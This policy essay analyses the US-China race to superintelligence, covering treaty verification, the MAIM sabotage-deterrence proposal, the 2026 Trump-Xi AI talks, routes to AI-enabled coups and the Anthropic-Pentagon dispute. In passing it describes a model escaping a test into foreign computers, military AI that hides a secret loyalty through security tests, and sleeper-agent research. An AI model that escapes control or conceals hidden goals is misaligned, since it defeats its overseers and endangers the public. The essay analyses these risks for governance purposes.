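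*Against racing to AGI* uses different payoffs, starting with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and lone restraint 0. To account for the risks of racing and doubts about whether AGI would bring dominance, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone to 3 and for a mutual race to 1, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, racing is still never worse than holding back. Both choices are worth 3 if the rival holds back, and racing is worth 1 instead of 0 if the rival races.

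The case for restraint therefore needs another reason, and they offer the benefits of cooperation, such as joint work on safety techniques and on preventing misuse. If those benefits raised the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 4, holding back would be better whenever the rival was more likely than not to do the same. They warn readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers, and the same caution applies to all of these games.

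Both papers also simplify by treating each country as a single player, although the American government would have to restrain its own competing companies before it could promise anything to China.

### Could anyone check an agreement?

Aschenbrenner objects that cheating on a treaty, or "breakout", would be too easy. He also points to the poor record of climate treaties, which he thinks should have been much easier. The comparison is a little unfair, because a climate treaty needs most of the world's economies to change how they produce energy, while only a few countries could build superintelligence soon.

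Katzke and Futerman reply that in a trust dilemma, neither country wants to break an agreement unless it thinks the other already has, so inspectors would only need to give each country reasonable confidence in the other. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of their argument, adds that the more dangerous a race would be, the more imperfect the inspections both sides could tolerate.

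Verification could help even if Aschenbrenner is right about the temptation to cheat. Suppose that racing alone is worth 12 and keeping the agreement is worth 10, so that the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the rival discovers the cheating early enough to catch up, both countries will be racing and the cheater will get only 1. A cheater can therefore expect less than 10 if the chance of early discovery is above about 18%. If racing alone is worth 20, that chance has to be above about 53%. Such chances would be hard to achieve only if cheating had to be discovered within weeks, as it might if a lead of a few months were decisive.

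Inspections can also reveal too much. An inspector who sees enough to confirm that a factory isn't making a banned weapon may also learn which weapons it is making. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this risk is the main reason arms control is so rare. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe found that the problem is easier when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, and when neither the army nor the economy already depends on the technology.

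AI in general fails both tests, and Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty to control all of it. They think a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need the very largest data centres, which satellites can see, and because no hospital or army relies on superintelligence yet. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and chips that help show how their owners use them could provide further evidence. Countries could also keep military AI and the computers that train new models in separate buildings, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military AI.

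This argument was more convincing when the paper came out than it is now. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell AI to the public, which requires enormous data centres too. They may reach superintelligence gradually, selling each new model along the way, which would leave inspectors with no separate project to look for. A government might also hide a data centre inside a factory that already uses a lot of power. Katzke and Futerman concede that checking would get harder if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power.

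An agreement would therefore probably have to limit something more specific than "superintelligence", such as the computing power used in one training run or the amount of AI research that machines may do without people. Inspectors would need access to the computers to check either limit, which again raises the problem of secrets. Katzke and Futerman consider political will a bigger obstacle than technology. They may be right, but leaders are less likely to support an agreement if they doubt that anyone can detect cheating.

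They also think a treaty would need little enforcement, because both sides would comply for fear of setting off a race. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed much harsher measures in Time magazine in 2023. He wanted an international halt to the most advanced AI development, with countries willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

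### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a way for rivals to restrain one another without much trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI. Under their proposal, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a state that made an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

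The sabotage would escalate by steps:

1. Spies find out what the rival is building and where.
2. Insiders or hackers quietly spoil the work, for example by interfering with a training run.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre or its power supply.
4. The armed forces attack data centres physically.
5. As a last resort, the state threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that physical strikes could be aimed at energy infrastructure as well as at computers.

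Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they are advocating attacks. They present MAIM partly as a description of what frightened governments would do anyway, and partly as a way to make that less dangerous. But a prediction from people this prominent may make sabotage seem more normal. A similar doubt applies to Aschenbrenner's government project, which he also called a forecast. Their paper isn't fully independent of *The Manhattan Trap*, because they thank Katzke in the acknowledgements for contributing to the draft.

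MAIM would make racing alone less attractive. Racing would be a bad bet if rivals could reliably stop the racer from winning, even if it could expect to survive a victory. That could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

For this to work, each government has to know roughly how far its rivals have got and be able to damage their projects. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that this is already possible, because frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, most laboratories have weak security, and the supply chains for advanced chips are fragile. The paper recommends that states discuss in advance what would provoke sabotage, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals panic. Later, states could add inspections and ways to check where chips are. Hendrycks and Khoja hope MAIM would hold for some years, until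 governments could move to something more stable.

This conflicts with Aschenbrenner's advice to lock down the laboratories. A country can try to stop thieves from copying a model while leaving the data centre exposed to attack, but many measures against theft would also protect the data centre. Keeping spies out also makes it harder for a rival to see that nothing alarming is going on.

### Would the threat work?

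The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND doubt that MAIM would deter a determined state. A state would lose its project if it gave the project up, just as it would if rivals sabotaged it, so it might as well try. If victory were worth 20 times the project's cost, a 90% chance of sabotage would still leave a 10% chance of victory, which would be worth twice the cost.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would lose more than its project. It would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow its research, and its rivals would escalate further in response to each step it took. Ignoring their warnings would also show them that it wanted dominance. This is a decent argument that MAIM could slow a race. Hendrycks and Khoja also make a stronger claim, that no state would race at all costs against such a response. The argument supports that claim only if the later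 steps in the escalation are frightening enough, and those steps are also the most likely to start a war.

Nuclear deterrence also has a clear line, because everybody would know that a nuclear attack had taken place. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney find no equally clear line in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing one at fully autonomous AI research, which they call intelligence recursion. They add that deterrence can survive some vagueness. For example, American generals have said that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid.

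But an attack on a power grid is at least visible. AI has already begun to speed up its own development, and laboratories could hand the remaining work over to it gradually. A foreign intelligence agency would have to judge from outside when human researchers were no longer needed.

Timing is another difficulty for this kind of deterrence. David Abecassis, who examines what it would need in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), has argued that recursion might take only days or weeks, too little time for a rival to react. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. That would allow time for sabotage, but it would also make a small lead less decisive. MAIM is most useful if progress is fast enough to frighten a rival but slow enough for the rival to interrupt.

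Hendrycks and Khoja often answer critics by saying that the danger comes from superintelligence itself. They argue, for example, that faulty intelligence could lead a state to attack too early with or without MAIM. They have a point, and agreed rules would probably be better than improvised ones. Their comparison with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme is less reassuring, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas a state that attacked American or Chinese data centres would be attacking a nuclear power.

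*Against racing to AGI* supports further study of deterrence but raises several problems that could get worse with time. If laboratories became very good at stopping hackers and insiders, rivals might be able to threaten them only with missiles. Better algorithms and chips could eventually let developers manage without huge data centres, leaving less to sabotage. States might also train their most capable systems to police and outmanoeuvre a rival, which could encourage those systems to seek power. But deterrence could also allow years of additional safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or an open race carries the greater risk of nuclear war.

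They also point out that MAIM can restrain leaders only if those leaders already believe in it. A government that saw AI as an ordinary industrial technology wouldn't understand why a foreign power was threatening its data centres, and might treat the first act of sabotage as plain aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that Chinese analysts are as alert to the stakes as American ones. They may be right about the analysts, but China's public plans give little sign that its leaders share that view.

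### The talks of 2026

The United States and China have agreed to much less than a treaty or a system of deterrence. Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments published accounts of the results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh. The countries agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Their armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

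Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", though Xinhua's English list still uses "AI". The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for the technology in general, so the term doesn't show that either leader expects what Aschenbrenner expects.

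The incident channel could help in some of the situations that worry Katzke and Futerman. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into Chinese computers, China might mistake the accident for sabotage. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation if the Chinese government believed it. CBS News reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

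Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they had agreed to establish minimum guardrails, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the most specific result on television the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, he says that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. The second rule is narrower, so an AI that chose targets for a single drone might comply with it while breaking the first.

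Voice of America (2026) reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. China said more generally that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Compliance would be hard to check in any case, because an inspector who saw an officer approve a strike couldn't tell whether the officer had thought about it or just accepted the machine's advice.

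The published terms don't limit how capable an AI either country may build, or let either country inspect the other's data centres. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres that Chinese customers can rent. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that, on the day of the meeting, the two leaders also publicly disagreed about whether countries should govern AI together.

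The shorter version of *The Manhattan Trap* had recommended starting with a bilateral dialogue, in which officials and technical experts would reach a shared understanding of the dangers and then work out how to verify restraint. The September text commits the two governments only to exchange views. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to settle tariff cuts and the future of their trade truce.

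## Would an American victory protect democracy?

An American victory in a race to superintelligence would protect democracy only if the United States remained a democracy afterwards. It matters which country is ahead, because a dictatorship could do frightening things with the technology. But an American president or the head of an AI company could do many of the same things, and the usual checks on them depend on other people being able to refuse to cooperate.

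### Why the winner's government matters

Aschenbrenner fears a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow because its AI-run army and police would never disobey. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, describes the tools of such a regime in more detail. Swarms of armed drones could defeat foreign armies and follow every citizen. An AI system that read everybody's messages could list the people who disagreed with the government, including those who had never said so openly. A personal AI agent could use years of information about someone to slowly change their opinions, and a "virtual Bismarck" could advise the regime on using these tools.

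Amodei thinks the Chinese Communist Party has the clearest path to such a state. China is second only to the United States in AI, and its autocratic government already uses AI surveillance, including against the Uyghurs. He adds that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

An American victory wouldn't necessarily help people in China. Aschenbrenner would have America promise not to interfere in a defeated China's affairs, and the Party could then keep watching its citizens with AI far short of superintelligence. Amodei sees a similar danger if nobody wins, because rival powers might hold one another off while each represses its own population, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The premise is therefore a better argument for protecting people outside China than for freeing the people in it.

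Aschenbrenner trusts America with this power because of what he calls "the wisdom of the Framers", who divided authority between Congress, the president and the courts. He has good reasons to prefer that system. An American who thinks the government is abusing AI can sue it, publish the evidence and vote against it, whereas China's courts answer to the Communist Party. These advantages would matter most if AI arrived slowly enough for judges and legislators to respond.

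### An advantage over one's own citizens

Katzke and Futerman agree that a United States that stayed democratic would be a better dominant power than China or Russia, but they doubt it would stay democratic. If superintelligence can defeat every foreign army, it can also defeat the American one. Whoever controls it, perhaps one company, the head of a government project or a few security officials, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country.

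Constitutional checks rely on officials and soldiers to obey the law when their superiors don't, because a court can't enforce its own rulings and Congress can't arrest a president who ignores it. If machines replaced those people, the checks would still exist in law, but their effect would depend heavily on whose orders the machines followed and whether they would refuse illegal ones.

Katzke and Futerman think a race would make it harder to settle these questions well, because the project would have to be fast and secret, with no public input. They also suspect that it may be impossible to limit such a powerful system effectively. In that case, the best outcome Americans could hope for would be "enlightened despotism", which is far from what the framers of the Constitution intended.

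This objection is strongest if Aschenbrenner is right about how powerful superintelligence would be. If superintelligence gave only a modest advantage, American institutions would have a much better chance of coping with it, but losing the race would also be less dangerous.

Someone can accept the objection and still prefer an American victory to a Chinese one. The objection bears more on whether racing is worthwhile. Suppose that a Chinese victory would always produce a lasting dictatorship, and that without a crash programme America has a 60% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 90% chance of staying democratic. Democracy then has a 54% chance of surviving. If a secret crash programme raises the chance of winning to 80% but lowers the chance of staying democratic to 65%, democracy's chance of surviving falls to 52%. If the chance of staying democratic falls only to 80%, democracy's chance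 of surviving rises to 64% and the programme looks worthwhile. Nobody knows the real figures, but an argument that counts only the chance of winning omits the chance that America stays democratic afterwards.

### How someone could use AI to seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a small group, or even one person, might use AI that surpasses top human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking to take over a country. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

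Forethought thinks AI could remove that protection in three ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to them. Developers could build systems with a secret loyalty, and those systems might pass it on to the next generation of AI they help design. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves. The report describes several ways this could lead to a coup.

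| Route | What happens | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed command structure | Robot soldiers obey the head of state even when the order is illegal | An army that already relies on autonomous forces |
| Secret loyalty | Military AI passes its security tests, then follows a hidden master | Autonomous forces, and tests that miss the loyalty |
| Hacking | A small group disables some military robots and takes over others | Autonomous forces, and far better cyber tools than anyone else has |
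| Secret build-up | Automated factories make weapons, with no workers to raise the alarm | Very fast progress and control of a lot of industry |
| Conventional coup or gradual takeover | A leader uses AI for propaganda, surveillance and legal manoeuvres against opponents | Much better AI than the opposition has, but no robot army |

The last route needs the least new technology. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent for minor offences and leave supporters alone. Replacing civil servants with AI would also remove people who might refuse an order or tell a journalist about it, and none of these steps would have to look like a coup.

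Forethought gives no probability for any of this, and its detailed scenarios are illustrations. The idea of secret loyalties has some experimental support, since researchers have built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But those experiments provide little evidence about whether such a model could get through the checks an army would run before giving it weapons.

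Under the proposed safeguards, rules would require AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty into an AI, and would bar any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. Outside auditors would check the models, their training data and their training code for hidden loyalties. Several independent groups would have access to the best AI, and armies would buy from more than one supplier.

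This last recommendation conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan to merge the leading laboratories. Forethought shares his worry that the head of a private laboratory could overthrow the government, but it advises against centralising AI development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks. A merger would take power away from chief executives, but it could give a president exclusive access to the most capable AI in the country. Forethought also wants security against a project's own senior executives, which measures to keep out Chinese spies won't provide.

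The report concedes that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards. It suggests that removing some might require other people's consent, and that many would-be usurpers may be opportunists who would never try without the chance. But a close race with China would give a president a ready excuse to suspend the safeguards. Forethought itself expects military competition to push armies into deploying autonomous weapons too quickly.

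### How Amodei's position developed

Amodei still wants democracies to lead in AI, as he did in his 2024 entente strategy. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he calls for an end to sales of chips, chip-making tools and data centres to the Chinese Communist Party, and says this may be the single most important thing to do. He wants democracies to have the AI they need to defeat autocracies, and hopes a coalition with the best AI could contain them.

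He adds a ranking of who might misuse this power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, but democracies that are good at AI come second. Non-democratic countries with large data centres are third, because they could seize the computers and run other people's models on them. AI companies are fourth, which he admits is awkward for the head of one to say. They could, for example, use their products to brainwash millions of customers.

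Amodei worries that democratic governments could use AI to get around the usual safeguards, because AI tools need so few people to operate them. He says some of those safeguards are already eroding. He therefore proposes that democracies use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would completely rule out domestic mass surveillance and domestic mass propaganda. He is less sure about autonomous weapons, which could help defend Taiwan but could also let a handful of people run an army.

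Existing law may not be enough to prevent mass surveillance by the American government. Amodei thinks the government could probably record every conversation held in public without violating the Constitution. In the past nobody could have listened to so many recordings, but AI could transcribe them all and work out most people's loyalties. He would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment.

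He has also become less conciliatory towards autocracies. The five defences in the essay do not include his 2024 offer to share the benefits of AI with adversaries that stop competing. He wants democratic intelligence services to be able to weaken autocracies from the inside, and he raises the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. A Chinese leader could reasonably take this as a call for regime change, which would strengthen the incentive to attack or sabotage an American project.

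### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Within weeks of the essay, Amodei's company, Anthropic, was fighting the American government over two of these limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a contract worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude.

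In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for the first, and that surveillance law hadn't anticipated what AI could do. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

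Anthropic refused. *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, published the day before the deadline, said the label was reserved for American adversaries and had never been applied to an American company. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

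Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed less about military policy than their language suggested. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that operational decisions belong to the military and that his two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. He also offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost while the Pentagon found a replacement.

American courts have so far reached different conclusions. In August the California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and denied it a fair process. The judge doubted that officials feared sabotage, partly because they had kept negotiating with the company after punishing it. In September, however, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority found that the department "reasonably feared" that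 Anthropic might design Claude to prevent some national security uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

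The dispute gives some support to Aschenbrenner's trust in the Constitution, because a company defied the president and a judge ruled in its favour. But in April the appeals court had refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed one company's financial losses against having judges manage the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict". If judges defer this much during a conflict, they might also defer during a race that the government describes as a struggle for survival.

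Neither ruling bans the uses Anthropic objected to. The California judge said the Pentagon may choose whichever supplier it likes. One company's refusal therefore protects the public only if its competitors refuse too. Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought advises, makes it harder for one developer to control an army, but it also lets a government choose the developer that sets the fewest limits.

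The Pentagon's supporters object to a company setting those limits. AFPI, the America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier can't expect to become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". It believes that people accountable to the public should define the terms of war, rather than profit-seeking companies. This is a serious argument, and Amodei's own ranking of AI companies as a danger gives it some support. But accountability is a weak protection if a government can lawfully do things that legislators never imagined. Two civil liberties groups, ACLU and CDT (2026), filed a brief about how much data the Pentagon and other agencies already collect and the dangers of using AI for surveillance at home. A law passed by Congress would meet both concerns, since elected representatives would set limits that bind every supplier.

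### What does the argument offer everyone else?

People who divide the world into good democracies and bad autocracies assume that a country's government won't change. Karnofsky warned in 2021 that people are too sure who the good guys are, and Forethought finds that someone could use advanced AI to seize power in either kind of state. Even without a coup, Americans can't know who will lead their country when superintelligence arrives. Aschenbrenner now expects it in 2028, a presidential election year. One president could begin a government AI project and another, with very different views about how to use the AI, could finish it.

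Other countries would have even less say. Amodei writes that if only one country's military controlled AI equivalent to a nation of geniuses, a conflict with any other country would be like "a war between humans and mice". He is worried about dictatorships, but the comparison would apply equally to India or Brazil facing the United States. Forethought adds that a coup in the leading AI country might eventually give its leaders control over the rest of the world, so foreigners would bear the consequences of a constitutional failure they could not vote to prevent.

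The Pentagon dispute is a small example of how democratic limits can stop at the border. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but its terms for the Pentagon already allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. Many countries do these things and have reasons to, but a rule against mass surveillance of Americans does little to protect a German or a Kenyan.

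Aschenbrenner would offer governments outside an inner circle of American allies the peaceful benefits of AI and a promise not to attack them. Many of these governments might prefer that offer to Chinese dominance, but some might prefer a world in which no country could dominate the others, or an agreement they had helped to write. A government that accepted Aschenbrenner's terms would have to trust every later American president to keep the promise, after giving up the technology that might have let it resist a president who broke it.

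## What has the race argument done to policy and safety priorities?

Appeals to the race with China have delayed and weakened some American safety measures, but few of the people who made those appeals based them on the prospect of superintelligence. Most wanted the United States to stay ahead in an important technology, and politicians had wanted that for years before Aschenbrenner published his essay. Since April 2026, concern about national security has also led the government to check new models more closely and to influence who may use them.

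Futerman, a critic of the race argument, predicted that officials who adopted Aschenbrenner's view would see safety standards as distractions and make their decisions in secret. Only some of this has happened, and the timing alone doesn't show that the 2024 essays caused it. The evidence would be stronger if officials justified their actions with a claim that was fairly new to Washington in 2024, such as that whoever reaches AGI first wins for good, and if nothing simpler explained those actions.

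### Rivalry before the essays

In 2017, China's government announced its aim of leading the world in AI. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, gave its final report to Congress and the president in March 2021. It recommended raising federal spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026 and keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

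In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough. He wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in the most important technologies. Three weeks later the Commerce Department blocked sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Officials justified the controls by citing China's military modernisation and human rights abuses. They did not claim that AI would soon make one country dominant. The controls are probably the most important American measure against Chinese AI so far, and they came 20 months before *Situational Awareness*.

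### The reasons officials gave

The main decisions since then rest on quite different arguments.

| Decision | Main reason given | Role of AGI or superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Competitors could overtake the United States | None in its statement of policy or its objectives |
| Proposal for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, November 2024 | The first country to reach AGI could gain a lasting advantage | Central |
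| Vance's Paris speech, February 2025 | Too much regulation could kill a growing industry | Vance denied that AI would ever replace people |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | The leader sets standards and gains economic and military benefits | Not part of the case for winning |
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | AI can speed up American science | Automated research, without AGI as the goal |
| Approval of H200 chip sales to China, December 2025 | American jobs and revenue | None, and hard to square with a decisive advantage |
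| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | American leadership and better lives for Americans | In the name, as a new term for AI |
| Draft SAFE AI Act, December 2026 | Some models may be too dangerous to release | Includes limits on AI that speeds up its own development |

Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (Executive Office of the President, 2024), so the government had planned the memorandum before Aschenbrenner's essay came out. In it, Biden warned that the country risked "losing ground to strategic competitors". He also gave the American AI Safety Institute 180 days to seek tests of at least two leading models before their release, provided the companies cooperated. The testers would check whether a model could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously by itself, or automate the development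 of other dangerous models. Biden's officials evidently thought they could compete with China and look for signs of loss of control at the same time.

Less than a month later, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission came much closer to Aschenbrenner's argument. According to MeriTalk, the first of its 32 recommendations to Congress was to set up an AGI programme. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and a "DX rating" from the Pentagon. The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China* explains that this rating marks work of the highest national priority and gives it priority access to resources. One of the commissioners, Michael Kuiken, shared the premise that reaching AGI first would bring a decisive advantage. The Washington Times (2024) quoted him as saying that if China reached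 AGI first, the United States would be at "a perpetual strategic disadvantage". But the commission can only advise, and Congress has not set up the programme.

Vice President JD Vance started from a very different view of the technology. He told the Paris AI summit that AI "will never replace human beings", according to the transcript published as Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), which suggests that he did not expect AGI. Critics of the race often quote another line from the speech, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Vance also complained that regulation protects established companies, that European rules on privacy and online content burden American firms, and that Europe was driving away reliable power. Associated Press journalists Adamson and Madhani (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European efforts to curb AI's risks.

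In a passage quoted in Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance accuses authoritarian regimes of stealing AI to strengthen their armies and surveillance, and promises to stop them. China gave him a reason to protect American AI, but he had several other reasons not to regulate it. In December 2023, six months before Aschenbrenner's essay, Trump had promised to cancel Biden's AI order, citing censorship.

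### From safety to security

Three days after Vance's speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He was rejecting a security argument for rules, which is almost the reverse of Futerman's fear that security would be used to justify an emergency.

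Since its change of name, CAISI has kept voluntary agreements to evaluate models before their release, a process that the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces back to the Biden administration. But the firm says CAISI focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, where the risk is mostly that people will misuse AI. Biden's memorandum also listed "system autonomy". CAISI may well still test for it, but the official emphasis has moved away from the danger that worried Karnofsky most.

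International meetings changed in a similar way. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a shift in focus from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Governments may have made this shift because they worry about falling behind, or simply because they want the jobs and data centres.

The White House made its case for competition most openly in the AI Action Plan, whose title begins "Winning the Race". The plan described the prize as the power to set global standards, along with economic and military benefits. A country that lost these could still recover. The plan discouraged federal AI funding for states with burdensome AI laws, but it also recommended research into how AI systems work and how to control them, and continued testing for national security risks.

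Trump's order launching the Genesis Mission compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but it didn't create the national project to reach AGI before China that the commission had proposed. It directed the Department of Energy to connect government computers, scientific data and national laboratories so that researchers could use AI to make discoveries faster. Karnofsky's argument begins with automated science, so the mission could matter a good deal if he is right.

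### Selling chips to the other side

American leaders seem not to believe that a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the world, since they have allowed sales of chips that China was short of. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier controls. It reversed that decision in July, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25%.

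Lutnick had said in July that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. This makes sense in a contest for customers, because a Chinese company that builds its software around Nvidia's chips will find it harder to switch to Huawei's, and Nvidia can spend the profits on better chips. But it would be reckless in a race to superintelligence, because the extra computing power could help China finish first, and its reliance on American suppliers might not matter after that.

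People who do expect AI to be that powerful mostly opposed the sales. In January 2026, Amodei compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Belief in a decisive advantage can't have governed policy in 2025, because the government cited China as a reason to leave American developers alone but still let Nvidia sell to their Chinese competitors. This suggests that people sometimes used race talk to justify what they already wanted to do. Some officials may still have believed in a decisive advantage and lost the argument, and the White House also wanted rare earths and other things from China in the trade talks.

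The government has since become stricter, announcing new chip restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. Congress is also paying more attention. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that in early December members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he hadn't known about it.

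### How companies used China

Technology companies were using China as an argument against regulation long before 2024. When Mark Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in April 2018, a photographer captured his notes, which included a reply to any suggestion of breaking up Facebook. The reply was that a breakup would strengthen Chinese companies, an argument that did not depend on superintelligence.

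OpenAI's change of position is more revealing. In 2023 it called for licensing of the most powerful models, according to CSIS. But in May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for American leadership. That March, in its advice on the AI Action Plan, OpenAI had asked the government to shield developers from state AI laws and protect their right to train models on copyrighted material. It warned that America would effectively lose the race if Chinese developers could use all the data they liked and American ones couldn't.

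Huang invoked the race both to argue for lighter American regulation and to lobby for selling China more chips. In November 2025 he told the Financial Times that China would win, partly because of looser regulation and cheaper energy, and later softened this to say that China was "nanoseconds behind". Someone could consistently want light American rules and American chips everywhere, but both policies also suited Nvidia.

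The race argument has helped to justify attacks on state AI regulation, with mixed success. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, which supporters defended partly as a way to keep ahead of China. The argument didn't persuade senators who cared more about protecting children or about their own states' powers, and the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December Trump signed an order that described the country as in a race with adversaries for supremacy and directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

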